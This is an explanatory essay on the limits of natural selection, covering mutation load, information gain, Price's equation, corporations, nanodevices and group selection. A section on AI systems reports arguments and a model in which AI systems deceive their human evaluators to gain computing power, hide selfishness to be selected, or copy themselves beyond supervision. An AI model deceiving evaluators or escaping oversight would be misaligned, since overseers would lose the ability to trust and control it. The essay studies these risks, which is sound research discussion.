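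If the average individual carries 10,000 slightly harmful mutations and mating shuffles them at random, the number per individual has a standard deviation of about √10,000, or 100. If the half of the population with the most mutations dies, the survivors carry about 80 fewer than the average before selection. The population can therefore take on about 80 new mutations per individual in every generation without the average rising, compared with the one that Yudkowsky had allowed for.

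The inverse square comes from the same reasoning. A genome with *G* meaningful bases and a mutation rate of *u* per base acquires *G* × *u* new mutations each generation. Selection can remove about the square root of the number of mutations already present, and that number cannot exceed *G*. The population can therefore keep up until *G* × *u* is about √*G*, or *G* is about 1 ÷ *u*². For a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, this is 10¹⁶ bases, about three million times the size of the human genome.

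The figure of 10¹⁶ assumes that mates pair at random and that exactly the worse half of the population always dies. In nature, accidents and disease also kill many individuals with good genes, so 10¹⁶ is not a realistic estimate for an actual animal. The calculation does show that "one mutation, one death" cannot by itself limit a sexual species to 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky put a warning at the top of the essay and asked readers not to cite his figure. He maintained that only the mathematics he had attempted himself was wrong, and that the views of established biologists still stood. LessWrong's correction says the same. But one of those views, that a species gains about 1 bit per generation, was already in dispute.

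### Worden against MacKay

The argument about sixteen children came from a 1995 paper by Robert Worden, who defended it again in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). He gives the limit as log₂(*n* ÷ 2) bits per generation, where *n* is the average number of offspring per pair. He measures information in an organism's traits, not its DNA. For example, if half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and after many generations all have blue, the species has gained one bit. He argued that the limit holds with or without sexual reproduction, although he accepts that his proof was not rigorous.

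MacKay published a result that contradicted him in 1999 and repeated it in a 2003 textbook. In MacKay's model, a genome is a string of *G* positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation, and then the less fit half dies. When mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains at most about 1 bit of information per generation. When parents' genomes recombine, it gains about √*G* bits, which would be about 10,000 bits per generation for a genome of 100 million positions.

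Worden's main objection is that MacKay calculates fitness by adding up the good positions. A protein has to fold into the right shape, which depends on its whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing. Worden says fitness is more like a product, where one zero makes the whole result zero. His example is a new sense organ that takes 40 bits of design and gives a 20% advantage. It would almost never appear all at once, so he divides it into ten stages of 4 bits, each worth 2%. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population, so the whole organ takes about 1,300 and the species gains about 0.03 bits per generation.

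Worden is right if the stages in the example have to follow one another, as variant B had to wait for variant A. But multiplication alone doesn't slow selection down. If each good variant multiplies fitness by 1.01, the individuals with the most good variants are still the fittest, and selection can favour all of them at once. The problem arises only when a variant is useless without certain others.

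Worden also objected, reasonably, that MacKay had not properly defined information. Wei Dai came across the same problem in 2007. He imagined a pupil who has to guess the answers to a true-or-false test, and a friend who has seen the answers but can send only one bit. The friend should say whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, so that the pupil can give that answer to every question. With 10,000 questions, this raises the expected score from 5,000 to about 5,040. Since one bit can add about 40 correct answers, counting correct answers, or good positions in a genome, does not measure how many bits were received.

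### Better definitions and higher limits

Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, avoids this problem by defining the information that selection has put into a genome as the longest message a breeder could send through it. In the paper's example, a geneticist in prison can send a message to a colleague outside only by breeding fruit flies. After many generations she releases them, and her colleague catches one, reads its genome and decodes the message. Since he catches only one fly, every fly has to carry the whole message.

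This definition applies to the dispute between MacKay and Worden. If flies start with random genomes of 10,000 positions and breeders keep the better half of the flies each time, the first generation gains about 40 good positions. By Watkins's formula, these amount to only about half a bit, which is within Worden's limit of 1 bit per generation for parents with four offspring. After ten generations, if mating reshuffles the genes thoroughly each time, the flies have about 400 extra good positions, or about 46 bits, while Worden's limit would allow 10. MacKay overstated the gain by counting positions as bits, but sexual species do exceed Worden's limit in his model.

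Watkins mainly studied how much information selection can maintain against mutation. In his model, the limit grows as 1 ÷ *u*² with sexual reproduction, as in Wei Dai's simulation, but only as log(*N*) ÷ *u* without it. To come close to the higher limit, a species needs a population of at least about 1 ÷ (4*u*), which is 25 million for a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸. It also needs a very long genome, in which selection influences each position only slightly and the information is spread over all of them. Watkins describes such a genome as, in a sense, an error-correcting code, which is the kind of loophole Aaronson had looked for.

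Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They compare the range of outcomes that evolution would produce with selection and without it, and define information as the difference between the two, in bits. If selection fixes the letters at 100 positions and leaves the others to chance, it has added 200 bits. The most that a population can gain in one generation is

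*k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is the population size, *C* measures how much fitness varies between individuals, and *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. This limit can be *N* times higher than Kimura's and Worden's. It also applies to information in an organism's traits, so Worden's complaint about MacKay's definition does not affect it.

A population can approach the limit only when selection on each gene is weak. If only carriers of one variant can reproduce, the variant takes over in a single generation, but most of that selection speeds up the takeover without changing where the population ends up. Weak selection slightly raises a variant's chance of eventually taking over, and it yields far more information for the same variation in fitness. In one of the team's simulations, each of 40 individuals had 1,000 genes. Each gene had a good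 and a bad form, and each good form multiplied fitness by 1.01. Selection maintained less than a tenth of a bit of information per gene, but 88 bits in total.

Hledík and colleagues calculated that selection could in principle specify a tenth of the genome of a human-like species with an effective population of 10,000 in about a million generations. That is 600 bits per generation, compared with Yudkowsky's figure of 1 bit. They doubt this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. They also give no general limit on how much information a genome can maintain, and say claims about any real organism's genome would need more work.

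Evidence from human DNA also counts against the cap of 100 million bases. Hledík and colleagues cite an estimate that selection constrains 8.2% of the human genome, or about 250 million bases. Many of those bases probably hold less than 2 bits each, because other letters would work as well, so their total information could still be close to 25 megabytes. Yudkowsky's point that the protein-coding genes fit under the cap only weakly supports the cap, because most of the human DNA that selection conserves doesn't code for proteins (Hledík 2024, *Genetic information and biological optimization*).

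### How much of "stupid" survives?

Yudkowsky's strongest comparison is with a programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. She can make one part because she plans to add another later, change several parts together, and learn from a single test. Natural selection can do none of this. The later work on information does not change that, because its high limits apply to variants that help independently.

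Yudkowsky went too far when he treated selection as weak overall. In a sexual species it can act on thousands of variants at once, and no known theorem limits mammals to 1 bit per generation. He replied that the fossil record fits an average of about 1 bit, since species don't seem to gain thousands of bits per generation. He may be right about the average, but if so, the causes would be the supply of useful mutations, changes in the environment and the dependence of one adaptation on another, rather than a fixed limit on deaths.

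Yudkowsky also quoted the biologist Cynthia Kenyon, who claimed over dinner that a graduate student can achieve in an hour what evolution could not in a billion years. This is plausible for some tasks, but the formulas don't establish it. He acknowledged that people could not yet build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. His practical advice, that no human planner should make random changes to a strategy and then wait 768 rounds for a 3% improvement, required only the arithmetic for a single variant.

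## Do corporations, nanomachines and AI systems evolve?

Many people expect evolution to continue in whatever comes after animals and plants. The computer scientist Perry Metzger thought this was unavoidable. He argued that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics, so getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation". Yudkowsky objected in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (17 November 2007) that Metzger had not asked how much selection pressure there would be. A little selection can weed out bad companies, but building something like an eye takes selection in a consistent direction over thousands of generations.

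### Price's equation

To measure selection, Yudkowsky used an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s. He wrote out only its simplest form, for traits that offspring inherit exactly, and mentioned that other cases need a correction. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives the whole equation:

*w̄* × Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

Here *z* is an individual's value for some trait, *w* is the number of offspring it leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. Δ*z̄* is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is the population average of each individual's difference from the average *w* multiplied by its difference from the average *z*. E is an average over the population, and Δ*z* is the difference between a parent's trait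 and the average trait of its offspring.

In the louder rattle example, 10% of the snakes carry a gene that gives them 3% more offspring. Let *z* be 1 for carriers and 0 for the rest, so that its average is the gene's frequency, and let *w* be 1.03 for carriers and 1 for the rest. Average fitness is then 1.003. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.0027, and dividing it by 1.003 still gives about 0.0027. If offspring always inherit the gene, the second term is zero and the frequency rises from 10% to about 10.27%.

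If copying errors destroy the gene in 1% of the carriers' offspring, the second term becomes negative, and the frequency rises only to about 10.17%. If the errors affect more than about 2.6% of these offspring, the gene becomes less common even though its carriers still have 3% more young.

The equation also shows why a trait that helps everyone equally does not spread. Yudkowsky imagines a "Frodo gene" that saves its species from extinction. Carriers and non-carriers benefit equally, so the gene does not covary with relative fitness and its frequency stays the same.

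Some biologists think the equation is too empty to be useful. According to Frank, one group of critics compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's quip that the secret of success is to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is true by definition, but he values it because it separates selection from every other cause of change, such as mutation or better food. It describes a single generation, and following a population for longer requires adding assumptions about fitness and inheritance.

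The equation therefore applies to companies and robots as well as rabbits, as long as someone can say which descend from which. Yudkowsky was slightly wrong to write that it "only operates to the extent that characteristics are heritable". When offspring don't resemble their parents, the equation still holds, but the second term cancels the first.

### What happens when inheritance is poor

Suppose reliable companies spin off more new companies than unreliable ones do. In each generation, the average parent, counted once for each company it spins off, scores one point higher for reliability than the average company. Each new company takes half its habits from its parent and half from the business world at large, so it keeps only half its parent's lead over the average company.

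After one generation, the average company is half a point above the norm. The next parents are 1.5 points above it, and their offspring average 0.75. The generation after that averages 0.875. The average never gets past one point, whereas with perfect inheritance it would reach a hundred points after a hundred generations. If selection stopped, the lead would halve each generation and fall below a thousandth of a point after ten.

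Yudkowsky made the same argument in words. If great-great-grandchildren don't much resemble their great-great-grandparents, selection can accumulate for only about four generations, because the effects of earlier selection have faded.

Animal breeders also find that offspring often show only half of their parents' superiority, yet the breeders' gains can build up over many generations. The missing half was mostly due to luck, such as good feeding, and the genes behind the other half are passed on intact. The offspring fall back towards the average of their parents' generation, which keeps rising, whereas the companies in the example fall back towards a fixed norm.

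### The seven conditions

Yudkowsky ended the essay with a list of seven conditions that together are enough for evolution to produce complex adaptations. He had discussed corporations and nanodevices, and the last column of the table applies his list to AI systems.

| Condition | Corporations | Nanodevices with encrypted instructions | Present AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| They replicate | Occasionally, through spin-offs | Yes | People copy them |
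| Their traits vary substantially | Yes | Hardly at all | Yes between models, no between copies of one model |
| They vary substantially in how much they reproduce | Somewhat | Hardly at all | Yes: some run in many copies, and developers withdraw others |
| The same traits keep going with higher reproduction | Only while the market stays similar | There is little variation to go with it | Only while developers and customers want the same things |
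| Offspring inherit traits accurately over the long run | No | Yes | Copies do, but new models inherit only in part |
| New individuals often make up much of the population | No | Only until the raw material runs out | Yes |
| All of this continues for many generations | No | No | Not so far |

The fourth condition involves correlation, which Yudkowsky incorrectly defined as covariance divided by variance. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Dividing by one variance instead gives the slope of a regression line, which shows how much one quantity changes, on average, for each unit of the other.

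In Yudkowsky's own example, A ranges from 0 to 9 while B ranges only from 50.0001 to 50.0009. If B rises in exact proportion to A, the correlation is 1, the highest possible, but his formula would give either about 0.00009 or 11,250, depending on which variance one used. He is still right that two quantities can be perfectly correlated while one of them barely varies, which makes their covariance tiny. Since Price's equation depends on covariance, anyone who can keep a population nearly uniform can keep selection weak.

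### Companies and their routines

Corporations compete, sometimes have offspring and sometimes die, but *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* gives two reasons why they don't evolve much. First, companies don't pass on their traits reliably. Much of a company's character comes from the people who run it, and a chief executive can't be copied when the company spins off a subsidiary. Second, there have been too few generations. Yudkowsky estimated that even if companies copied themselves as accurately as DNA does, they would have gone through at most ten generations.

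Yudkowsky accepted that bankruptcy removes incompetent companies, which makes the surviving ones look better than average. But he compared this to the night sky, where stars that explode soon after forming are less likely to be visible. A star that burns longer does not pass its longevity on to other stars, so astronomers should not expect stars to have intricate parts for saving fuel.

If one company in eight survives, bankruptcy supplies 3 bits of selection. But a complex feature such as an accounting system may take hundreds of bits to specify, and nearly all of them come from the people who designed it.

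The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who helped found modern evolutionary economics, treated a company's routines, or regular ways of doing things, as playing the role of genes. A routine can outlast the managers who introduced it, and it can spread without the company having offspring, because its use grows as the company expands. For example, if a tenth of all shops use a certain method of restocking, and the chains that use it grow 3% more each year than the others, the method's share rises to about 10.27% in a year.

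One reader of the essay cited Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats the business plan, broadly defined, as the thing that evolves. Another doubted that business plans replicate accurately, because people understand the same idea differently. Others pointed out that companies copy good ideas from rivals and pass on documents and software as well as habits.

The spin-offs lost half their lead because they fell back towards a fixed norm, but if every company imitates the most reliable ones, the norm itself rises and the improvements add up. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger for whole companies than for their routines. People still invent most new routines and decide which to copy, often with some idea of why they work. The gradual improvement of business methods is therefore weak evidence for what blind selection can achieve.

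### Machines that copy themselves

Self-copying nanodevices, machines built atom by atom, are a harder case for Yudkowsky because they could copy their instructions as accurately as a computer copies a file. He relied on a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them. A mutant device would then have useless instructions instead of slightly different ones, and selection would have no variation to act on.

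An error could still spread without being in the instructions. Yudkowsky imagined a robot arm that fails to pick up one carbon atom when it builds another arm, so that the new arm has the same fault. If the fault let a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000, the advantage would be about one part in 100 million.

The devices would also soon run out of material. Even if each needed only one atom, a population that started with one device and doubled every 1,000 seconds would use up the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe after about 266 doublings, which would take three days. In that time, the faulty devices would gain on the others by about two parts in a million.

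After that, new devices could appear only where old ones were destroyed. Limited resources therefore don't guarantee evolution, which also needs a large part of the population to keep dying. Yudkowsky found this the most frightening thing about "grey goo", a common name for runaway nanodevices that eat the Earth. The goo might be so durable that less than one further generation would pass before the Sun died, and nothing interesting would ever evolve from it.

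One commenter doubted that anyone would follow the encryption rule, because a device that must decrypt its own instructions is at a disadvantage and cannot adapt to new threats. Encryption stops evolution only if every maker uses it, so Metzger could reply that makers also compete.

Another commenter pointed out that selection can have enormous effects without producing anything complex. In the commenter's example, nanodevices copy themselves until a built-in breaker switches copying off. When there are a million, a mutation destroys the breaker in one of them. The others stop, while the mutant and its descendants keep doubling. After 20 more doublings there are about as many mutants as ordinary devices, and after 40 there are about a million times as many. The commenter added that a few space colonists who used up resources recklessly to spread faster could likewise come to dominate the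 frontier without evolving any new abilities.

This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's list, which is about complex adaptations. Losing a breaker is simple, and many different faults could cause it. But anyone judging whether a population of machines is safe also needs to consider such single steps, because passing his test doesn't protect against them.

### Would selection make AI systems selfish?

AI systems are unusual because different processes supply the faithful copying and the variation that the seven conditions require. People can copy a trained model exactly, as often as they like, but selection can't act on differences between identical copies. The variation comes from new models, which developers design and train. A new model may inherit code, data and methods from an earlier one. If its developers train it on text that the earlier model wrote, it may also pick up some of that model's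 habits. A habit passed on at half strength each time will fade, as the companies' reliability does, unless developers or customers keep favouring the models that have more of it.

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection will nevertheless shape AI systems for the worse. He reasons that competition between companies and between countries will decide which systems spread, despite attempts to make them safe, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that nothing motivates them to cooperate with people.

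In one of Hendrycks's examples, a careful company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a less careful rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes make more money, so other companies copy it. Lawless agents can therefore spread even if nobody wants them to be common. Hendrycks does not think it would be enough for some developers to build altruistic systems, because less altruistic ones would outcompete them. He also expects AI systems to evolve quickly, since the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and software could go through many generations in minutes.

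*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" broadly, for any trait that expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense. An AI that helps its developers build a more intelligent but less understandable successor counts as selfish, whatever its goals are. This broad definition makes it more plausible that selection will favour selfish systems, but it doesn't follow that those systems will want power or resist being switched off.

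### The comparison with dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet the usual minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. They point out that dogs meet them too, and that many breeds are now gentle because breeders kept the obedient dogs and killed the dangerous ones or prevented them from mating. Meeting the minimal conditions is therefore no reason to expect selfishness. Hendrycks's argument requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces, and they accuse him of shifting from the minimal meaning of natural selection to this one.

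They count something as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill.

They also deny that competition between companies necessarily makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious failures in the airline's security, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

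The comparison with airlines depends on whether people can see what they are selecting. Plane crashes are public, but tests may miss an AI system's hidden faults. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that understands how people are choosing between systems and hides its selfishness in order to be selected. They reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so selection would not explain the selfishness. They add that for deception to evolve in the Darwinian way, it would have to grow gradually over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

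### Selection by people who can be fooled

One such reason comes from a mathematical model published the following year. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. A system's fitness is its share of that computing power. Harris replaces biology's small, random mutations with a branching tree of programs, in which a successor can differ greatly from its parent and no program appears twice.

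In biology, Price's equation implies that average fitness never falls when offspring inherit fitness exactly, because the covariance of fitness with itself is a variance, which is never negative. Harris shows that this result need not hold when AI systems design their successors. A line of programs could become steadily less fit if each one designed a worse successor.

In the model, a program's success depends on how its whole line of descendants does in the long run. Suppose that a program's descendants alternately multiply by 4 and by 1 from one generation to the next. After ten generations there are 1,024 of them. A steadier line that multiplies by 2.1 every time has about 1,668, although its average multiplier is lower. Harris then assumes that fitness has an upper limit, and that every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants like itself, so a successful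 design need not be lost. Under these assumptions, the population comes to consist of programs with the highest fitness that the process can reach.

Suppose the human evaluators can be deceived, so that a system's score is its real ability plus whatever it gains by misleading them. A system with ability 7 that gains 2 points by deception scores 9 and gets more computing power than an honest system with ability 8. Harris proves that when deception adds to fitness in this way, evolution selects for both ability and deception.

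The first deceptive system in this model only has to produce outputs that lead evaluators to overrate it and therefore select it. This can happen by accident, without selfishness or a plan, so Boudry and Friederich's charge of circularity doesn't apply. Their other objection, that developers would notice and respond, still has some force because the model leaves out any such response. It also leaves out communication between AI systems. Harris has shown what follows if deception gives a system an advantage, but whether it does depends on how good the evaluators are.

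Harris suggests judging systems by their performance on well-defined computational tasks, which is harder to fake than a good impression. This would reduce the reward for deception, but in the model, if there is no limit to how harmful a system can be, catastrophic outcomes remain possible even when fitness reaches its maximum.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares the speed of three kinds of evolution. Darwinian selection can be extremely slow when the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit improvements their parents acquired, is faster. Evolution in which the agents themselves generate and select new variants is faster still, if they learn well enough. But if the criterion for success is wrong, a faster process only arrives sooner at the behaviour that the criterion rewards.

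This supports Hendrycks's worry about speed, but also Yudkowsky's view of where complexity comes from. Designers and training supply nearly all of what makes an AI system work. If a company picks the best of a thousand candidate models, its choice adds only about 10 bits of information. That choice could still matter a great deal if it is between an honest model and a deceptive one, just as a single broken breaker can determine whether nanodevices stop copying.

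### If AI systems controlled their own copying

Both sides agree that AI systems could become dangerous if they began to copy themselves without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich write that such systems could "go feral", like farm animals that escape and breed in the wild. If the systems then competed for computing time and money over many generations, they could evolve the drive for survival and power that Hendrycks fears.

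They doubt, however, that very intelligent systems would leave their traits to blind evolution for long, since they could choose those traits themselves, as people increasingly do for crops and livestock. If so, Metzger was wrong to compare evolution to gravitation, because a sufficiently capable planner could end evolution. Whether planning would end it may depend on how many planners there are. A single system in charge of all copying could keep every copy identical, as encryption does for nanodevices. If several rival systems each planned their own development carefully, the ones that copied themselves fastest would still come to outnumber the rest.

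## What happens when people breed for a target?

Farmers and scientists have long chosen which animals reproduce, but they have not always got what they wanted. Two of Yudkowsky's essays discuss examples. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* uses beetles as evidence against biologists who had expected wild animals to limit their own breeding, and *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* presents hens as a warning to anyone who hopes to use evolution as a tool.

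### The theory of restraint

When foxes eat nearly all the rabbits, most of the foxes starve. Before 1966 several biologists, among them Vero Wynne-Edwards and Warder Allee, believed that predators avoid this by breeding less than they could. They explained this restraint by group selection, which acts through differences in the survival or reproduction of whole groups. They argued that restrained groups would keep their prey and send out colonists to refill the territories of groups that had starved. *On The False Allure of Group Selection* (Tooby, 2023) describes Wynne-Edwards's version, in which animals reproduced less so that the local group did not outgrow its environment.

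Restraint in breeding is hard to sustain because other foxes can eat the rabbits that restrained foxes spare. Suppose half the foxes in a group have two cubs each, the other half have three, and all the cubs are equally likely to survive. The restrained foxes' share falls from 50% to 40% in one generation and to about 31% in the next.

Several readers objected that elephants and lions really do have few young. Yudkowsky answered that having few young requires no sacrifice. A bird that lays eight eggs and raises 30% of the chicks has 2.4 surviving young on average, while one that lays four eggs and raises 75% has 3, so selection on individuals favours the smaller clutch. The dispute was about animals that leave fewer surviving descendants than they could, for the benefit of others. George Williams set out in his 1966 book to show that "group-related adaptations do not, in fact, exist". Wilson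 (2017) quotes this line in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* before arguing for the opposite view.

### Why group selection is usually weak

A trait can decline inside every group and still become more common overall. Suppose there are two groups of 100 foxes. In the first, 80 foxes are restrained and food is plentiful, so restrained foxes leave 2 surviving young each and the others leave 2.5. In the second, only 20 are restrained and food is scarce, so restrained foxes leave 0.8 each and the others leave 1. The restrained share falls from 80% to about 76% in the first group and from 20% to about 17% in the second. Across both groups it rises from 50% to about 58%, because the first group has more than twice as many young.

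This gain is hard to sustain. If the groups stay apart, restraint keeps declining within each until it disappears. If foxes move freely between them, the groups become alike and none keeps an advantage. Groups also tend to last for many generations, so selection between them is slower than selection between individual foxes.

*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* gives the condition for restraint to spread as

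*C* ÷ *B* < *F*ₛₜ

where *C* is the cost to the restrained animal, *B* is the benefit to others, and *F*ₛₜ is the average relatedness between an animal and the neighbours that benefit. This is Hamilton's rule rearranged, with neighbours in place of a brother. If *F*ₛₜ is 0.05, a fox that gives up one cub has to enable its neighbours to raise more than 20 extra.

Yudkowsky also cited a computer simulation in which altruism reduces an animal's fitness by 3%, groups made up entirely of altruists are twice as fit as entirely selfish ones, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of the animals that die. Under these conditions, altruists and selfish animals coexist. If the groups have 50 members instead, or altruism reduces fitness by 6%, selfishness takes over completely. If altruism reduces fitness by more than 10%, it survives only in groups of about five.

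He thought it implausible that foxes met such conditions. But he had no figures for real foxes, and he admitted he had forgotten which species the original dispute was about. The simulation shows that the theory of restraint requires strict conditions, but it can't rule out that some species meet them.

### Wade's beetles

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade created the right conditions in a laboratory, using *Tribolium castaneum*, a small beetle that lives in flour and sometimes eats its own eggs and young. He reported the experiment in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976) and published a longer paper, *An Experimental Study of Group Selection*, in 1977.

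Wade started each population with 16 adult beetles and counted the adults 37 days later. In one treatment he founded the next populations with beetles from the largest populations, and in another with beetles from the smallest. In a control series each population founded one successor, so selection could act only between individual beetles within each population. He repeated this for nine generations.

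The control populations shrank from over 200 adults to about 50, which Wade attributed to individual selection. Group selection had an effect within a generation or two, and at times the selected populations differed from the controls by more than 200%. Further tests traced the differences partly to cannibalism, and partly to body weight, development time and the number of eggs females laid.

Yudkowsky wrote that in the populations selected for small size, "the adults adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae". Binghamton University's *Beyond 'survival' of the fittest* (2026), an article about a review that Wade co-wrote, confirms that beetles in this treatment evolved to eat eggs. Neither that article nor the abstract of Wade's 1976 paper mentions a preference for females, and one reader of the essay complained that its account of the study was not completely accurate.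 Fecundity also changed, so some of the difference in population size may have come from females laying fewer eggs, which is close to the restrained breeding that the essay says did not happen.

The essay's larger omission is the half of the experiment in which Wade selected for large populations. Those populations stayed much larger than the controls, even though individual selection was pushing the other way. This treatment also resembles the theory of restraint more than the treatment for small populations does, because in that theory the successful groups are the ones that send out the most colonists. The experiment therefore supports Yudkowsky's warning that selection can meet a target by ugly means, but it also shows that group selection can overpower individual selection when an experimenter arranges it.

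### Predicting what one would like

In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky asked why the early group selectionists had not thought of cannibalism. He imagined a tribe that expects a food shortage. Someone might propose that each couple have only one child until the shortage is over, but nobody would propose that everyone have as many children as possible and then eat one another's daughters. Nobody would suggest chewing off their own toes, either. A human brain searches for solutions that rank high by human preferences and doesn't consider most of the others.

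Natural selection doesn't search in that order. A gene variant for eating other animals' young would quickly displace one for voluntary restraint in breeding, and neither mutation is obviously less likely than the other. Yudkowsky thought the group selectionists, like the amateur with his kinder elephant, had started from the outcome they wanted and so never looked for other ways to keep a population small.

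One reader replied that Yudkowsky was predicting the theory's downfall after it had already happened. Another pointed out that people short of resources have often enslaved their neighbours and stopped them from having children, so Yudkowsky's picture of a fair-minded tribe was also too optimistic. Yudkowsky answered that he had not claimed that no human would think of eating girls, only that the idea would not occur to his readers and had not occurred to the group selectionists.

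Yudkowsky offered no letters or notebooks to show how these biologists had reached their idea, so his diagnosis is a guess about their psychology. They may have started from the observation that many animals breed slowly, as a reader of the earlier essay suggested. The diagnosis still suggests a useful check, which is to try to list the unpleasant traits that would meet the same criterion before expecting selection to produce something pleasant.

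### Muir's hens

Egg farmers want the most eggs from a whole henhouse, but for a long time breeders chose the hens that individually laid the most, and judged cockerels by how many eggs their daughters laid. A hen may lay more than her neighbours because she turns food into eggs more efficiently, or because she drives them away from the food.

Suppose nine hens share a cage, and a gene variant makes its carrier more aggressive, so that she lays ten extra eggs a year and each of her eight cage mates lays two fewer. The carrier lays the most eggs, so the breeder picks her. Once every hen has the variant, each gains ten eggs a year from her own aggression and loses sixteen to that of the others. The average hen now lays six fewer eggs a year than before the breeding began.

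William Muir, an agricultural scientist, compared two ways of breeding hens for egg production. According to Binghamton University, he first bred from the most productive hen in each cage, which produced an extremely aggressive strain, and output per cage fell. In a parallel experiment, he bred from all the hens in the most productive cages. Their descendants were docile, and output per cage rose by 160% in five generations.

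Muir's 1996 paper reports that yearly mortality in shared cages fell from 68% to about 9% in the group-selected line, and that eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237 a year, counting hens that died during the year. *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* reports slightly different figures, with average survival rising from 160 days to 348 and egg mass per hen from 5.3 kg to 13.3 kg. By those figures, a living hen produced about 33 grams of egg a day at the start and 38 at the end, an increase of only about 15%, so most of the gain came from keeping the hens alive.

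According to the essay, 20% of the selected hens had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 54% of a control group and 89% of a commercial line with untrimmed beaks. Breeders had managed this violence by trimming beaks or housing hens alone, so the programme that raised egg production had also produced hens that could not safely live together.

### The reply from multilevel selection

Muir caged the daughters of one father together, so cage mates were sisters or half-sisters. A gene that made a hen gentle therefore often benefited copies of itself in her cage mates, as in Hamilton's account of helping relatives. The result can be described as group selection or as kin selection, which is selection through effects on relatives. Wilson notes that many biologists now regard the two theories as equivalent, because either can give the correct change in gene frequencies.

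Supporters of multilevel selection hold that selection often acts on individuals and groups at the same time, and that analysing the two separately reveals causes that a single average hides. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* cites a review by Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, who found that group selection had been effective in every laboratory experiment on it. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (Marín, Clark, Philson and colleagues, 2026) examined 280 studies and reported solid support for multilevel selection. Few of these researchers want to revive the older theory that animals evolve to act for the good of their whole species, which Peter Turchin, who supports multilevel selection, calls "naïve".

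Critics remain unpersuaded by group selection. Pinker (2012) wrote in *The False Allure of Group Selection* that the idea makes less sense the more carefully one thinks about it. Tooby called the removal of group-selection thinking the most important advance in evolutionary biology since Darwin.

The laboratory results establish that group selection can work. They are much weaker evidence of how often it is strong in the wild, because the experimenter replaces whole groups every generation and prevents migration from reducing the differences between them. The review of 280 studies doesn't settle that question either, since it includes artificial selection and breeding, and a count of studies doesn't measure the size of an effect. The review, which Wade co-wrote, also defends a position that some of its authors have held for decades.

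Yudkowsky conceded more to multilevel selection than the title of his essay suggests. He wrote that any calculation that ignores how a population divides into neighbourhoods will be wrong, and that evolved enforcement "change[s] the game entirely". If a group punishes members that take too much, greed is less advantageous and restraint can survive in larger groups. He objected to assuming that group selection would be strong enough and that its results would be attractive.

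### Was Enron an evolution?

*Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* compares Muir's aggressive hens with the staff of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Jeff Skilling, who ran it, had every employee ranked by performance each year. According to the essay, the company dismissed the bottom 10% and gave the top performers large raises and bonuses. The essay quotes a post on GreyThumb, a blog about artificial evolution, which argued that Enron had selected for aggression and dishonesty because traders could improve their own figures in ways that hurt their colleagues.

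One reader objected that this was simply a bad incentive, because what was best for a trader was not best for Enron, and that evolutionary theory wasn't needed to explain the trouble it caused. Another replied that Enron did evolve, because the ranking provided selection and the employees provided variation by changing their behavior.

The objection is stronger, because Enron fails Yudkowsky's own condition of accurate inheritance, since new recruits did not inherit their habits from its most successful traders. Firing the bottom tenth each year also supplies little selection, about 0.15 bits a year or 1.5 bits in a decade. A trader who sees what earns a bonus can learn from that reward and change his conduct within days.

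The evidence that the ranking ruined Enron is also thin. In the GreyThumb passage, the writer is "sure" that traders could cheat or manipulate the system but gives no examples. The company collapsed after investors learned that its accounts had hidden large debts. Enron does resemble the henhouse in one way, because it rewarded individual results when it needed the whole company to do well.

### Programs that passed the test

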